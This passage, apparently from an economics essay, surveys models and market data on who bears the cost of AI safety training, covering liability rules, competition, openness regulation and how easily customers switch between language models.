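If a regulator requires each developer to reach 120, the provider still collects 625 examples and each developer collects 95. The provider has no reason to collect fewer, because each example it dropped would leave developers with more work and less money for fees. The developers do all the extra work, but the provider bears half the net cost through lower fees. Tsoy warns that a very strict rule could still make developers give up the model or drive the provider out of the market.

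The model also suggests that regulators can't always choose who pays. If a regulator moves part of the developers' existing liability for accidents to the provider, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability, by contrast, can increase safety investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which tends to reduce that investment.

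Tsoy found that competition leads developers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a developer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This is a better effect than competition between providers has in Leike's argument, but it applies only to harm that costs the developer something, through fines or a damaged reputation.

Tsoy's timing seems closer to how hosted models reach the market, since a provider normally sets its prices after training the model. But a firm with four engineers usually pays the listed price without negotiating. Tsoy also assumes that collecting more safety data never makes a model less useful, because the companies have already chosen the balance they want. This assumption rules out the performance tax that Leike worried about and that many experiments on real models found. Tsoy also assumes that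 the AI model gives developers only a modest cost advantage, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

### New providers and more open models

Developers can negotiate lower fees when providers compete. Tsoy argues that this need not change how much anyone invests in safety, as long as switching providers is somewhat costly. If switching were free, providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing. An open-weight model also gives developers a better bargaining position, but a developer that used one would have to do all the further safety work itself.

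However, rivals may not face the same safety demands. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, modelled an established company that risks its reputation if its model is unsafe and a newcomer that attracts less scrutiny. The established company has to use some of its training data to teach safety, which moves the model away from the answers that would perform best, no matter how much data the company collects. The newcomer can therefore match its performance with limited data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount.

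When both companies have limited data, the amount of data the newcomer needs grows in proportion to N^c, where N is the established company's number of examples. With settings based on language models, c falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as N increases. When c is 0.75, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, its rival needs eight times as much. When c is 0, collecting more data no longer increases the amount the rival needs.

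This is a mathematical form of Leike's argument, in which a less careful company benefits from a more careful one's performance tax. The proofs are about linear regression, a far simpler method than a language model, so the exponents aren't forecasts. The proofs also show that the newcomer needs more data the closer the two companies' safety requirements are, so a common standard would protect careful companies but make it harder for new ones to compete.

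Openness affects who can repair a model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the fine-tuning game so that the provider chooses how open to make its model and pays a penalty if the model is less open than the law requires. Openness makes a model cheaper for developers to adapt, but developers pay more of the running costs and the provider can charge them less. In the model, providers tend to keep their strongest models closed and make weaker ones partly open so that developers will improve them. Real releases follow a similar pattern. A developer who wants the best model may therefore have the least freedom to fix what alignment has damaged.

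Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, questioned how easily developers can switch providers. In their model, a developer learns how to adapt one provider's models, and this experience doesn't fully carry over to a competitor's. The provider may charge little at first to build that dependence. If a regulator required full openness, switching could become so attractive that the provider stopped trying to keep the developer and raised its price immediately. The developer might then adapt the model less than before.

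Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. Xu and colleagues found conditions in which a subsidy for using a model leads the provider to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. Their analysis doesn't cover safety, but a government that wanted to help small developers pay an alignment tax could run into the same problem.

### How easily customers switch

Market data support part of Leike's claim about switching. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied January to April 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection. Customers adopted better models quickly, and demand for a new model settled within a few weeks. Popular apps used several models at once.

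But customers on OpenRouter used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude was more expensive and scored lower on one coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4% without extended reasoning, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Claude's disadvantage was much larger than Leike's 10%, at least on these two measures. Some customers may have found Claude better at work that the test didn't cover, or had tools designed around it. Google also limited how much customers could use the free early version of Gemini, so part of Claude's lead may have been temporary.

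*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure and made a preliminary estimate that the short-run price elasticity was just above one, so a 10% price rise reduces use by slightly more than 10%. If customers treat a 10% performance tax like a 10% price rise, the provider loses about a tenth of its business at first, which is serious but not prohibitive. Leike was writing about the long run, when more customers would have had time to leave.

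Price differences between open and closed models are much larger. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet the study also found that open-source models consistently had less than 30% of the tokens, as quoted in the blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Many customers evidently pay for something that intelligence tests don't measure. This could include safety, but also speed, reliability or habit.

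Delay may matter more than a small performance tax, but none of these games includes time spent on safety work. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in its first 16 months on the market, or about 13% a month at a steady rate. A provider that spent an extra month on alignment could therefore fall further behind on price than one whose model cost 10% more to use.

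Customers also differ in how much they can tolerate before switching models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that businesses pay high prices for models in critical work, while hobbyists move to cheaper ones. The OpenRouter data probably exaggerate how readily the average business switches. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that large companies switch more slowly once they have tested a model and built it into their systems.

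None of these studies separates losses caused by safety training from those caused by other differences between models, so they can't show how many customers an alignment tax drives away. They do suggest which developers would bear the tax. A coding app that already uses four models can switch to another the same day, while the firm that summarises hospital notes would have to repeat its medical checks before switching, and might put up with a worse model for months.
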